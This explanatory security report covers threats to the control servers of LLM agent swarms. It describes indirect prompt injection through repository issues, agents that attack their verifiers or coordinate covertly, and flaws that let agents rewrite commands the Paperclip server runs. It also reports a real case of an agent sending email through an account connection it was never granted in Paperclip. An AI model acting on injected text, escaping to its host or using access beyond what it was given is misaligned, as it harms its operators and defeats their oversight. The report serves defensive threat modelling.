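# Threats to the control server of an LLM agent swarm

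## What a control server holds and who might attack it

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model choose its next step. The model reads a task, requests an action such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and requests another action, until it reports that the task is finished. A group of such agents under common management is called a swarm. The control server is the software that starts the agents, gives them instructions, passes messages between them and stops them. It also stores their configuration and credentials.

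Two related terms, "control plane" and "orchestrator", have narrower meanings. The control plane is the set of functions that decide which agents exist, what they may do and when they stop, as opposed to the work the agents carry out. The orchestrator is an LLM agent that plans a task, assigns parts of it to worker agents (each with its own tools) and acts on their reports. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agents at the software security organisation OWASP, described it in a January 2026 talk as the central agent that manages how tasks are distributed. The orchestrator runs under the control server and should have only the powers that the server grants it. In all these terms, "control" means administering a running system.

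### One task on its way through the server

In an invented example, a company's control server runs 20 worker agents on 40 code repositories, and an engineer wants to replace an outdated logging library in all 40. The task goes through seven steps, each of which crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

1. The engineer logs in and submits the request. The boundary runs between a person and the server, which has to establish who is asking and whether that account may start work on these repositories.
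2. The server starts the orchestrator with its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of any task) and the engineer's request. Both go to a model company, along with a provider key, the API key that authorises and bills the call. The boundary runs between the company and its supplier. Some operators place a gateway here, software that sits between the agents and several model providers and usually holds the provider keys.
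3. The orchestrator returns a plan that gives two repositories to each worker, and it requests 20 workers. Text from a model now becomes a request to the control plane, so the server has to check whether the orchestrator may start that many agents with those permissions.
4. Each worker receives an agent credential, a token that identifies it to the server or to a tool, and reads its repositories: code, comments, issue tickets, the documentation of outside packages. Strangers wrote some of this text, and it enters a model that acts with the company's permissions.
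5. The worker calls tools to run tests, download the new library and push its changes. Each tool has to check which agent is calling and what that agent may do.
6. The worker sends a report, which the server stores and passes to the orchestrator. This boundary runs between two agents, only one of which has read the strangers' text directly.
7. The server writes each event to the audit log. The boundary separates the log from everyone whose actions it records, because a party that can edit the log can remove its own traces.

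Most of these boundaries would exist in any business software, but the one where strangers' text enters the model is different. *Authenticated Workflows*, a 2026 design for protecting agents, notes that a model processes its prompt and the contents of a document identically, so it cannot tell a malicious instruction in a file from a user's request. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, whereas a well-built database keeps them in separate channels.

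The boundary between agent and tool is easier to guard in principle, but *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes, without giving a count, that systems in practice do not enforce authentication and authorisation for tool access. The paper also compares ways of connecting agents. Where a central orchestrator assigns the work, one faulty plan can spread errors through the whole system even if every worker follows its own specification. Where the agents also share a lasting record of plans and results, as in Microsoft's Magentic-One system, a misleading entry can stay in the record for several rounds before it leads to an unsafe tool call. The example company has this second arrangement, since its server keeps reports that later tasks reuse.

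*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) is a proposed design in which agents may only propose actions. Trusted controllers approve an exact action with exact parameters, and a separate gateway, which alone holds the credentials for the target system, carries it out. An agent's claim that someone has approved the action does not count as approval. *CONTINUITY* (2026), another design for controls around agents, likewise treats a proposed action only as data until a conventional program that follows fixed rules admits it.

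### What is worth protecting

Security engineers usually ask what an attacker gains by reading or altering an asset, and what its owner loses when it becomes unavailable. *Agentao* (2026), a design for running agents on local machines, applies these questions to source code, credentials, memory and audit logs. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists more assets, including the state of Git repositories and finite budgets, and *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) counts the channels through which data can leave the company as assets. A control server's assets fall into four groups.

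The first assets are the prompts and agent configuration. An outsider who reads the company's system prompts learns which tools the workers have and which actions their instructions forbid. FINOS, an open-source body for the financial industry, includes system prompt extraction in a catalogue of 32 threats to multi-agent systems because the prompts contain intellectual property and make follow-on attacks possible. Altering the prompts or configuration is far worse than reading them, because one changed line in the workers' shared prompt reaches 20 agents and 40 repositories at the next start. An ordinary error monitor would not detect the change, since nothing has broken. If the configuration becomes unavailable, the server cannot start new workers, or it starts them with default settings that lack the company's restrictions.

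Message data is everything the agents send and receive: tasks, reports, tool results, transcripts and stored memory. At the example company, it includes long excerpts from private code, any passwords that developers left in files the workers read, and perhaps a list of unfixed security flaws. An attacker who alters message data can steer the orchestrator with false reports. The damage may also outlast the task, since FINOS describes malicious instructions that persist in an agent's memory across sessions and users. Losing message data can also cause errors. He and Yu describe a case where a response never arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether its action took effect. If the agent repeats an operation that adds a new effect each time, the change happens twice.

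An attacker only needs to read a provider key or agent credential to misuse it, because a copy works as well as the original. A thief with the provider key can run models at the company's expense and use up its budget. A thief with an agent credential can act as that worker on its two repositories. An attacker who replaces the company's provider key with his own may be able to read the company's prompts in his account's logs, if the provider keeps such logs. When a key stops working, every agent that depends on it stops too, so a company with one key for all 20 workers cannot cut off a single misbehaving worker at the provider without halting the other 19.

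The last group is the control plane, including its stop command and audit log. An attacker who can only read it learns which agents exist, what they are permitted to do and where their supervision has gaps. One who can alter it hardly needs the other three groups, since he can start agents, widen their permissions and rewrite their prompts. Taking the control server offline may leave 20 workers running on valid credentials with nobody able to stop them, depending on how much each worker needs from the server. Deleting the whole audit log attracts attention, but MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, part of a public playbook for securing agents, describe a compromised agent that deletes particular entries and leaves a plausible trail.

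### Outsiders, insiders and injected agents

An outsider starts with no valid access and sees only what is public, such as a login page, an exposed network port, or the public packages that the company installs. They may want keys to use or sell, private code, or control of the agents. The server needs to check identity on every route into it, including routes its operator has forgotten, because one unguarded address is enough to let an outsider in.

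An insider has valid access and misuses it. He may be an engineer who copies code before leaving for a competitor, or an administrator who changes a prompt to suit his own opinions. When several customers or teams (tenants) share a server, it should keep each tenant's agents and data separate from the others'. A tenant who gets into another's data is also an insider, since his login is genuine. Because insiders pass identity checks, the useful defenses are narrow permissions, a second person's approval for sensitive changes, and a log that the insider cannot edit.

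The third adversary is a prompt-injected agent, which is part of the company's own software. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. He and Yu call it *indirect* prompt injection when the attacker places the text in something the agent will come across in its work, such as an incident ticket, a log or a tool's response. Suppose that one of the 40 repositories is public and a stranger files an issue there that includes an instruction to whichever agent reads it. A worker that follows the instruction becomes a prompt-injected agent. Its software is intact, its credential is valid, and nothing in the model's processing marks the instruction as coming from an outsider.

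The stranger may want anything the worker can do. FINOS describes attackers manipulating agents into searching files, environment variables, databases and key vaults for credentials, and into assembling a complete credential from scattered fragments. *CONTINUITY* assumes that outside content can make the planning model request any operation, with any arguments, to any destination. This may overstate what an attacker achieves on a given day, but it seems the right basis for design because the operator then does not have to guess how well the model resists.

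Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem: someone who lacks authority induces a program that legitimately has it to use it on their behalf. The worker can read the company's private repositories, which the stranger cannot, and can also post comments on the public one. If it copies private code into a public comment, it has used two permissions it holds, so a server that examines each request separately finds nothing wrong. Muruaga makes the same point about an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email.

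Muruaga argues from such cases that the consequences of prompt injection depend on how a system grants authority, and only partly on how robust the model is. An agent that cannot send data outside the system cannot leak documents, whatever text it reads. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an agent without dangerous permissions is often not very useful, and somebody still has to decide which actions to allow. In tests by He and Yu, a gateway rejected unauthorised requests and requests with altered parameters, and 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 single-use permissions succeeded exactly once per permission. But when they made the policy deliberately permissive, the gateway allowed an undesirable action. The tests used scripted requests and a mock target on one machine, so they give little evidence of how often a real model would misbehave.

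The adversaries can also act in sequence. An outsider who steals an agent's credential gains valid access, and the text used to inject an agent's prompt was usually written by an outsider. Distinguishing the adversaries still helps the operator identify which check could have stopped an attack. A password prompt stops an outsider who has no credential but has no effect on a worker that has already authenticated. According to He and Yu, an authenticated identity shows which process is calling but does not establish trustworthy intent.

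They also distinguish a compromised model from a compromised control plane. Their guarantees cover a compromised model but depend on the control plane staying uncompromised. *Authenticated Workflows* makes a similar assumption about its agent registry, policy store, logging and routing services, which make up much of a control server, and He and colleagues assume that the infrastructure under their monitoring agent stays uncompromised. Designs against prompt injection thus tend to assume the security of the component that outsiders and insiders would attack first.

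### Threat modelling with STRIDE

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system before somebody attacks it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes the traditional method, which is to divide the system into components, identify the trust boundaries, and go through a list of threat types at each boundary. The usual list is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed and named after the initials of its six categories. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) recommends it as a starting point for agents. Applying STRIDE to the example company gives the following results.

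| Category | What happens | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for someone else | An outsider presents a copied agent credential, and the server treats him as one of the workers |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | An insider with access to the database edits the system prompt of all 20 workers |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no reliable record ties him to it | All workers push code through one shared account, so nobody can tell which of them made a harmful change |
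| Information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who should not have it | A worker copies private code into a comment on a public repository |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users can no longer use the system | A flood of tasks uses up the provider key's spending limit, and every worker halts |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers beyond those granted | A worker with access to two repositories obtains a token for all 40 |

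The table covers the outsider and the insider quite well, but the injected worker is harder to classify. The table lists it under information disclosure, which is the result of the attack. When the worker obeys the stranger's text, nobody has used a false identity or altered a stored record. The event can count as an elevation of privilege, because the stranger gains powers. But an engineer who checks each boundary in turn could easily miss it, since every request there is well formed and comes from the right sender.

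Huang objects to STRIDE more broadly, arguing that it struggles with autonomous behaviour and does not explicitly consider interactions between agents. Others have tried to fix STRIDE itself. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, adds AI-specific threats such as prompt injection to the six categories and uses a set of models to find threats in system diagrams automatically. Huang instead built a new framework around the old categories.

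### What OWASP's multi-agent guide adds

His framework, MAESTRO, divides a system of agents into seven layers and is used to look for threats within and between them. OWASP adopted it in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (23 April 2025). The guide applies OWASP's earlier list of threats facing agents to systems in which several agents pursue shared or distributed goals, because OWASP holds that coordination creates new points of attack.

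In the example, the language models form the bottom layer. The next layers up are data operations, where the company keeps stored memory and documents; agent frameworks, the software it uses to build its agents; and infrastructure, the machines that run the system. Evaluation and observability covers monitoring and the audit log. Security and compliance cuts across all the other layers, and the top layer is the wider ecosystem in which agents interact with users, other agents and registries. A control server has parts in at least four of the seven layers, so an operator who treats it only as infrastructure will miss the prompts and the logs.

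The guide covers three systems: an agent that processes expense claims, the ElizaOS framework for agents that trade on blockchains, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The MAESTRO playbook, which third parties derived from the guide, summarises the findings. In the expense system, the most dangerous pattern involves three layers. The model invents a rule, a search of the policy documents returns a passage that appears to support it, and the agent approves the claim. Examining any single layer would probably not have revealed this. Other findings apply to a control server almost unchanged: service credentials left in a code repository, an agent that submits costly transactions in an endless loop, and clients that interfere with each other on a shared server. The playbook presents the findings as plausible scenarios based on real architectures,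 and none is a reported incident at a named organisation.

Under MAESTRO's *Agentic Risk Factors*, the same playbook names four properties that make existing threats worse. A model gives different outputs for identical inputs, and agents act without a person approving each step, have their own identities and permissions, and communicate with one another. Because of the first property, a worker at the example company that ignored a malicious instruction in yesterday's test may follow it today. The playbook concludes that preventive controls must not depend on the model complying, which agrees with the proposals of He and Yu and of *CONTINUITY*.

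Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reported in December that OWASP had published the list, along with two guides on governing and securing agents.

### The gaps that critics found

Four months after the guide appeared, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argued that it leaves out much of what can go wrong between agents. They propose 17 further classes of threat and judge that the guide covers seven of them in part and ten not at all.

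Their scenarios assign agents different roles. A planner (the orchestrator, in the example) breaks up the task, an executor carries out a part, a verifier judges the result, and a refiner changes it. In what they call unsafe delegation escalation, a verifier inherits permissions it should not have and starts to execute tasks. At the example company, an agent whose job is to review patches would start pushing them because the server had copied another worker's permissions to it. In a delegation pressure exploit, the planner forces a step through although the verifier objects. In another class of scenarios, an attacker splits a harmful job among several agents, each of which stays within its own rules, so a monitor watching any one of them would not detect the attack.

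One of the ten arises when a system filters or paraphrases the messages between agents, a defence used partly to suppress covert coordination. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that the rewriting can drop a detail from a database query, and the agent then receives wrong or even sensitive data. The seven partly covered classes include the gradual drift of a goal as agents hand a task down a chain, hidden backdoors in model weights that let copies of a model coordinate, and "emergent insider threats". These threats are agents that attack other agents in the same system, such as their verifiers, because their objectives conflict.

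They also propose four kinds of testing:

- robustness tests, which delay or corrupt messages on purpose, or plant false content in some agents and measure how far it spreads
- coordination tests, which measure whether the agents complete shared tasks and how consistently they decide
- safety tests, in which one agent suggests an unsafe action and the tester sees whether a second agent catches it
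- long simulations, in which the agents interact freely while the tester logs everything and looks for behaviour that nobody designed

The criticism is based on a comparison of texts, with invented scenarios for each class and no measurement of how often any of them occurs. Some classes are also threats only in a loose sense. "Reasoning collapse", in which a planner hands on vague subgoals and an executor then attempts invalid actions, needs no attacker, and an operator could reasonably leave it to ordinary quality testing. Unsafe delegation escalation deserves more attention, because the control server assigns the permissions and could refuse to pass them on.

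A later paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), rates OWASP's work more favorably. It scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, and OWASP's agentic security initiative came first with 65.3%. The paper also states that no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category of threat, so the percentage is presumably a share of the available points and not of the threats. A generative model produced the original list of threats, and a single certified professional did the initial expert review, so the ranking may hold but the score's decimal place means little.

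Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt set out to describe what agents do to one another, so none of their 17 classes covers the theft of a provider key or the takeover of the control plane. They leave those conventional attacks to the guide they are extending. For the company with 20 workers, though, a stranger who can log in as the administrator is a more urgent problem than what the agents do to one another.

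## How outsiders, tenants and agents could take over Paperclip

Until April 2026, a stranger could take over a default network installation of Paperclip, open-source software for running teams of AI agents, without anyone's password. Paperclip does everything a control server does, though reporters usually call it a control plane. Bernstein (2026), the documentation of a competing tool, dates Paperclip's launch to 2 March 2026 and reports that it had more than 55,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub by 19 April.

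Researchers and users have since published at least eleven security advisories on Paperclip. An advisory usually includes a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, and many have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue.

Layani's *Breaking the Paperclip*, published by Oasis Security in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the flaws. Oasis sells access management for AI agents, and the report ends with a pitch for it. Its technical claims are still well supported, since Paperclip changed its code in response, and The Hacker News' *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Attackers Run Host Commands via Malicious Agent Imports* (2026) confirms two of the main repairs from the published source code.

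### Why defining an agent means running a program

One Paperclip installation can host several "companies", each a tenant with its own agents, tasks and settings. Human users have what Paperclip calls "board" access. The instance administrator ranks above them and runs the whole installation. Agents have their own credentials.

An agent runs at intervals, when a scheduled signal called a heartbeat wakes it. According to Paperclip's documentation, the server then looks up which adapter the agent uses and with what settings. An adapter is the software that starts the agent's program, collects its output and records the cost. Most of the built-in adapters start a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex.

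The process adapter is more general. According to Paperclip's *Process*, it "runs an arbitrary command on the same machine as Paperclip", which is useful for a team whose agent is just a script. Paperclip's *Adapters Overview* notes that the adapter menu marks it as "Coming soon". It already works if set up through the programming interface or an import, so an administrator who knows the product only from its screens may not realise that it is available.

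An import bundle is a file from which Paperclip can recreate a whole company, including its agents, their adapters and the adapters' settings. A bundle can define an agent that uses the process adapter, along with the command it will launch. Waking the agent launches the command. Layani concludes that anyone who can add and wake such an agent can run code with the operating-system privileges of the Paperclip server.

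An attacker who gets this far doesn't need a bug in the adapter, which is working as intended. Agent configuration is executable code, so anyone allowed to edit it can run programs on the server. In a shorter article of the same title, Layani compares an agent's configuration to a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions that a server follows to build and start a program. Engineers already review Dockerfiles as they review code, but few would think to review an AI employee's job description that way.

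What an attacker gains depends on the machine. According to Layani, it could include application data, source repositories, locally stored credentials, agents' secrets, and internal services that the machine can reach. If the company with 20 workers and 40 repositories ran Paperclip, an attacker might be able to copy its provider key and private code with one command.

### The outsider who approved his own credential

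The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The entry in GitLab's public vulnerability database, *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), dates the advisory to 10 April, less than six weeks after Paperclip's launch. The flaw affects installations that require a login, accept connections over a network and keep the default registration settings.

With those settings, anyone could register without an invitation or proof that they controlled an email address. That is not unusual for a web service, but Paperclip also let users approve their own requests for command-line credentials. A stranger could therefore register, request a lasting credential with board access and activate it by approving the request.

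The credential should still have been useless for a takeover, because Paperclip reserved the creation of new companies for the instance administrator. But the import route, which also created a new company, checked only for board access. A stranger could import a company with an agent and a command of his choosing. The import made him a member of that company, so when he woke the agent, he passed the membership check and Paperclip ran the command. The Hacker News counts six requests from registration to command.

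According to Layani, the false assumption was that a self-issued credential is safe enough. The developers' assumption that importing is just moving data seems equally important, because it led them to guard importing less closely than the equivalent action under another name. The check on waking the agent worked correctly but did not stop the attacker, who had become a genuine member of a company that should not have existed.

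Paperclip's fix applies the same check to previewing and running an import. Only the instance administrator can now preview or import a bundle that creates a new company, and a bundle for an existing company requires access to that company. Layani lists 2026.416.0 as the fixed version. Registration remains open by default, and he describes no change requiring a second person to approve a credential. The fix therefore depends on new accounts having few powers, and operators with no reason to admit strangers should also close registration.

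Any control server must apply the same permission check to every route that leads to the same result, whatever the route's name suggests, and must not let anyone approve their own access.

Other routes had no check at all. Paperclip marked requests without a login as coming from nobody and passed them on, so each route had to reject them separately, and some did not. GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026) covers several routes that answered these requests. According to Layani, they revealed the instructions that Paperclip gives its agents, the server's version and deployment mode, and, if the caller knew a run's identifier, the issues connected with that run. The score is 8.3, although Calderone of Suzu Labs, in SC Media's *paperclip authorization bug exploited leads to control plane takeover*, considers the flaw much less important than the others.

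He is probably right about the data, but the design error deserves more attention. When developers must add an access check to every route separately, they will sooner or later miss one. Paperclip added the missing checks and more tests for them. Layani recommends that the server instead refuse every request unless its developers have put the route on a short list of public routes.

### A web page that passed for the developer

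Paperclip also has a local mode, which requires no login. It is the default for a developer trying Paperclip on his own computer and the recommended mode for a single operator. The server listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself and which other machines cannot reach directly. Paperclip therefore treated every request to that address as coming from the developer and gave it the instance administrator's permissions.

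But the developer's web browser runs on the same computer and executes code from every site he visits. Browsers normally contain this danger with the same-origin rule, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's responses. The rule compares the names of sites rather than the machines behind them, and whoever owns a name decides which machine it leads to.

In an attack called DNS rebinding (DNS is the internet's directory of names and addresses), the attacker points his site's name first to his own server and then to the visitor's computer. The browser treats both as the same site and allows the requests. Because they come from the local machine, Paperclip grants them administrator powers. The page can then import a company and wake its agent, as in the attack on the network version, and the attacker's command runs with the developer's privileges. The attack requires a developer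 to open the page while Paperclip is running, but no password or stolen cookie. The advisory, GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7, has a severity score of 9.6.

Oasis demonstrated this on macOS with the Firefox browser. The Hacker News notes that public evidence does not show the same result for every browser and operating system. This limits how many developers the exact attack endangered, but hardly excuses the design, because Paperclip itself had no defence.

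Layani describes the assumption as "Localhost means the local user". Paperclip now checks the name a request is addressed to before assigning an identity, so a request carrying the attacker's site name fails. As a second layer of protection, a restricted form of import now refuses the process adapter, and newly imported agents go through the company's approval procedure where approval is required.

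The operator's requirement is that network location must never count as proof of identity. Calderone would also require an explicit login even in local mode. This seems the better rule, because a check on names stops the web page, but other software on the computer may also reach the loopback address. A malicious program already running as the developer would gain little from Paperclip, but an agent confined to a sandbox could gain a great deal if the sandbox leaves that address open.

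The advisory for this flaw lists no fixed version, while other records mention 0.3.1. The Hacker News found that release 2026.416.0 contains the check and that its internal files give the version as 0.3.1, so the two numbers appear to refer to the same code.

Moving from local mode to a version with logins creates another way to take over Paperclip. The server prints a one-time link at startup, and the signed-in user who opens it becomes the instance administrator. Paperclip's *Deployment Modes* warns operators to treat the link as sensitive. If an operator sends startup messages to a shared log, a colleague who reads them could open the link first and take control of the installation.

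### One company's user with another company's agent keys

Suppose two customers, A and B, each have a company on the same Paperclip server. An engineer at A has a valid account and should be able to manage only A's agents, which includes listing, creating and revoking their keys.

For those three operations, Paperclip checked that the caller was a logged-in human user, but not that he belonged to the company that owned the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-3xx2-mqjm-hg9x* (2026) explains that the engineer at A only had to supply the identifier of one of B's agents to get a new key in readable form, which let him act as that agent inside B. He could also cut off B's agents from the server by revoking their keys.

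The later checks could not catch the attacker. The agent belonged to company B, so Paperclip recorded the new key as belonging to B too, and every route that checked whether the key's holder could work in B correctly allowed it. The server's only error was issuing the key. An operator who investigated afterwards would find what looked like ordinary actions by one of B's own agents.

A second advisory on the same routes, GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026), adds that the caller did not need to belong to any company. A newly registered account was enough. Both advisories have a score of 9.9, and their scoring differs from that of the 10.0 flaw only in that the attacker needs an account. This difference hardly matters on a server with open registration, because an outsider can become a tenant by registering.

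The server wrongly treated every authenticated user as authorised. GitLab lists 2026.416.0 as the fixed version without describing the change, but the missing step is clear enough. Before a server acts on an object, it has to check that the caller may act on that particular object. This check needs to be strictest where the server creates credentials, because a credential issued by mistake will pass every later check.

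The second advisory also criticizes Paperclip's earlier repair, which fixed the import route without a search for the same mistake elsewhere. The advisory places that fix in version 2026.410.0, but Layani gives 2026.416.0 for the same flaw, so operators should trust only the later release. A report of one missing check is a good reason to inspect every route that handles companies, agents and keys.

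Tenants could also falsify their own company's records. When a user approved or rejected a request, Paperclip recorded whatever name the user's software gave for the decision-maker, without checking it against the login. GitLab (2026) gives the example of a decision recorded in the chief executive's name. If the request was to "hire" an agent with a monthly budget, the false name was also recorded as the author of the budget. This would undermine a rule that a second person must approve sensitive changes, because the log would show an approval that person never gave. A server should take the name in its audit log from the authenticated session and ignore any name in the request.

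### An agent that could edit what the server runs

Agents need some access to the control server to collect tasks and report results. Paperclip also let an agent use its own credential to change its own adapter settings. One of these settings was a command that prepares the agent's workspace, the folder where it works.

The server ran that command with its own privileges, so an agent that rewrote the setting could run any command on the host the next time Paperclip prepared a workspace. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) describes this as an escalation from the agent's runtime to the server's host. The attacker might be someone who stole an agent's key, or an outsider whose injected instructions the agent followed.

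How much an agent gained from the flaw would depend on where it ran. Paperclip can direct agents on other machines over the network, and the flaw gave such an agent access to the server's computer, which it should not have had. An agent on the same machine was already closer to the server's files, but local agents often work under limits on which folders they may change or which commands they may run. Those limits would not apply to a command started by the server.

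The flaw's score of 8.8 is lower than those of the tenant flaws mainly because of the CVSS setting for whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. This is set to yes in the tenant advisories but no in the agent advisory, even though the agent advisory describes damage to the host. With the setting changed to yes, the score would also be 9.9. An operator who repairs flaws strictly in order of score would leave this one until later, perhaps wrongly.

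Tenants and agents could also have combined the two flaws. A user of company A who created a key for one of company B's agents would have held the credential that this flaw required. GitLab's advisories treat the flaws separately, so the combination is an inference from their text, but it suggests that a breach of either boundary, between tenants or between agent and server, could have led to a breach of the other.

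Paperclip's developers had apparently assumed that an agent's settings affect only the agent. Version 2026.416.0 fixes the vulnerability, though GitLab does not describe how. Operators need to ensure that an agent's credential cannot change anything the server later executes. The agent should instead submit such changes as proposals to a human or a trusted program, much as *KedgeFlow* requires for agents' actions in general.

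A second setting held the command that cleans up a workspace when Paperclip archives it, and GitLab records that the server ran this command exactly as written. Testers on Windows 11 used it to write a file, extract details about the computer and open a program. In local mode, this required no login. A third setting held the location of the agent's instruction file. GitLab reports that the server would open the file at any location the agent entered, including sensitive files elsewhere on the host.

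GitLab's *GHSA-w8hx-hqjv-vjcq* (2026) describes a related flaw in the service that runs workspaces. Any agent could run commands there and read the server's environment variables, which held API keys, database credentials and the secrets used for its login tokens. The flaw's severity score is only 7.3, partly because the attack needs some action by a user, but an attacker with the token secrets might be able to log in as other people.

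Paperclip has so many dangerous settings that a list of those an agent must not change would be hard to keep complete. A safer approach would be to list the few settings an agent may change and refuse changes to the rest.

One advisory describes a real incident that involved no attacker. A user had connected his Gmail account to ChatGPT, but not to Paperclip. According to GitLab, an agent that Paperclip ran through OpenAI's Codex could use the connection anyway, and it sent an email from his account. After he intervened, it sent more messages to retract the first. This is one user's report from his own installation, but it shows that an agent's powers can come from outside the control server, in this case from an account that its tool shared. An operator who checked only Paperclip's settings would not have found the permission.

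### Whether anyone has attacked Paperclip

Researchers have demonstrated or described all the attacks covered so far, but there is little evidence on whether criminals have used them.

In April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA classified CVE-2026-41679 as having only a working demonstration. On 26 June, the security company VulnCheck reported no sign of attacks. Its weekly bulletin, *New exploits for FOSSBilling, Apache Solr, Langflow, Pyquokka FlightServer, ThemeFusion Avada Builder* (2026), counted just over 3,300 Paperclip servers on the public internet and warned that attacks might begin because the flaw was so easy to use. Also in June, Rapid7 added an automated version of the attack to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. As of 5 August, The Hacker News had still found no authoritative report of real attacks.

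GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) relays an entry from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and a network of European incident response teams. The entry, dated 17 August, marks the flaw as exploited, cites a response team's report of successful exploitation and gives a confidence of 75%. It lists the type of exploitation as unknown and does not name an attacker or a victim.

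This is therefore an official claim that somebody has broken into a Paperclip server, but there is no public account of what they did there. It deserves more weight than SC Media's headline, which also uses the word "exploited", because the article under that headline covers only Oasis's research. The same GCVE record includes a statistical forecast from mid-September that put the chance of exploitation activity in the following month at about 19%, higher than for 97% of catalogued flaws. No comparable claim of exploitation exists for the tenant flaws, the agent flaw or the attack through the browser.

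Little evidence of attacks should not reassure an operator much, because a company may never notice that an attacker controls its server, or may choose not to disclose it. VulnCheck reported that it had seen no attacks, but it had only just added Paperclip to its coverage.

### Real attacks on Langflow and Flowise

The attacks on Langflow left much clearer evidence. Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes in a diagram, called a flow, which a server then runs. Like a Paperclip company, a flow is configuration that can contain code.

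Langflow lets users publish flows that anyone can run without logging in. The route for these public flows also accepted a replacement flow definition from the caller and executed the code in it without isolation (CVE-2026-33017, CVSS 9.3). Running only the flow stored on the server would have been harmless. Srivastava, who found the flaw, told reporters that requiring a login would break public flows altogether. He thought the right fix was to stop accepting definitions from the caller.

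He reported it on 26 February 2026, and Langflow published its advisory on 17 March. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attacks within 20 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). No public exploit existed yet, so the attackers had apparently built their own from the advisory's description. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports scanning after about 20 hours, working attacks within 21, and the collection of configuration files and databases after 24. The stolen keys and credentials also gave the attackers access to connected databases.

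Operators had little chance to protect themselves in time by updating. When The Hacker News reported the attacks, the fix was in a development version. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the finished version, 1.9.0, to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies. In the meantime, operators could restrict the vulnerable route or take the server off the public internet, which Sysdig advises in any case.

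Langflow users have also been attacked from another user's account, which is still only a hypothetical risk for Paperclip. In versions before 1.9.2, a logged-in user could run another user's flow by supplying its identifier, because the server never checked who owned the flow. Flows often contain API keys and other credentials. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes an attacker who ran other people's flows and prompted the flows to output these keys.

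Sysdig, which watched the attacker, considered this a minor part of his work. He made two requests with the ownership flaw and spent most of his effort on CVE-2026-33017, since code execution on a single server already gives an attacker everything. Where a provider isolates each customer's flows in a separate sandbox, code execution in one sandbox does not reach the others, but the ownership flaw does, because the platform itself starts the victim's flow with the victim's credentials. Even sandboxes that work perfectly therefore do not remove the need for an ownership check.

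Attackers have tried to exploit at least four other Langflow flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) documents the oldest, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports one that attackers began using around the start of September 2026.

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | First known attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Whether a caller had logged in before it ran his code as part of a validity test | By 5 May 2025, four weeks after publication | Intruder |
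| CVE-2026-33017 | Whether a public flow was the stored one | Within 20 hours of the advisory of 17 March 2026 | The Hacker News |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Whether a caller had logged in before it evaluated his custom component | 24 June 2026 | VulnCheck |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Whether the caller owned the flow | 25 June 2026 | Help Net Security |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Whether a request for a profile picture asked for some other file | 19 August 2026 | CrowdSec |
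| CVE-2026-0768 | Whether a caller had logged in before it ran his Python code | By 1 September 2026 | Arghire |

These dates show when somebody noticed an attack, and the first attack may have come earlier. The date for CVE-2025-3248 is the day CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws, so the four weeks are an upper limit and do not prove that attackers were slower in 2025. The evidence for CVE-2026-0769 is requests seen on VulnCheck's decoy servers. For CVE-2026-33497, CrowdSec saw matching requests from 275 addresses between 19 and 31 August, which are evidence of attempts but little evidence of how many succeeded.

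That last flaw also shows why updating may not be enough. The files an attacker could read included the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who has copied it can keep producing valid tokens after the operator installs the repaired version, so CrowdSec tells operators to update and then replace the key.

VulnCheck's June bulletin put the number of Langflow servers on the public internet at about 33,000, ten times its figure for Paperclip. The two figures come from different search services, and neither shows how many servers ran a vulnerable version. Attackers have targeted Langflow more visibly than Paperclip, perhaps partly because more of its servers are exposed and because a single request was enough to exploit CVE-2026-33017. On 18 October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit another critical Langflow flaw that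 allows remote code execution. Attackers also run campaigns that search such servers for model keys.

The evidence is far weaker for Flowise, another visual tool for building agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* mentions a critical flaw that gave attackers full control of the server, but reports no attacks, dates or number of exposed servers. Langflow's 20 hours is not a measured figure for Flowise, but Flowise operators would be unwise to plan for much longer, because Langflow's attackers needed only the advisory.

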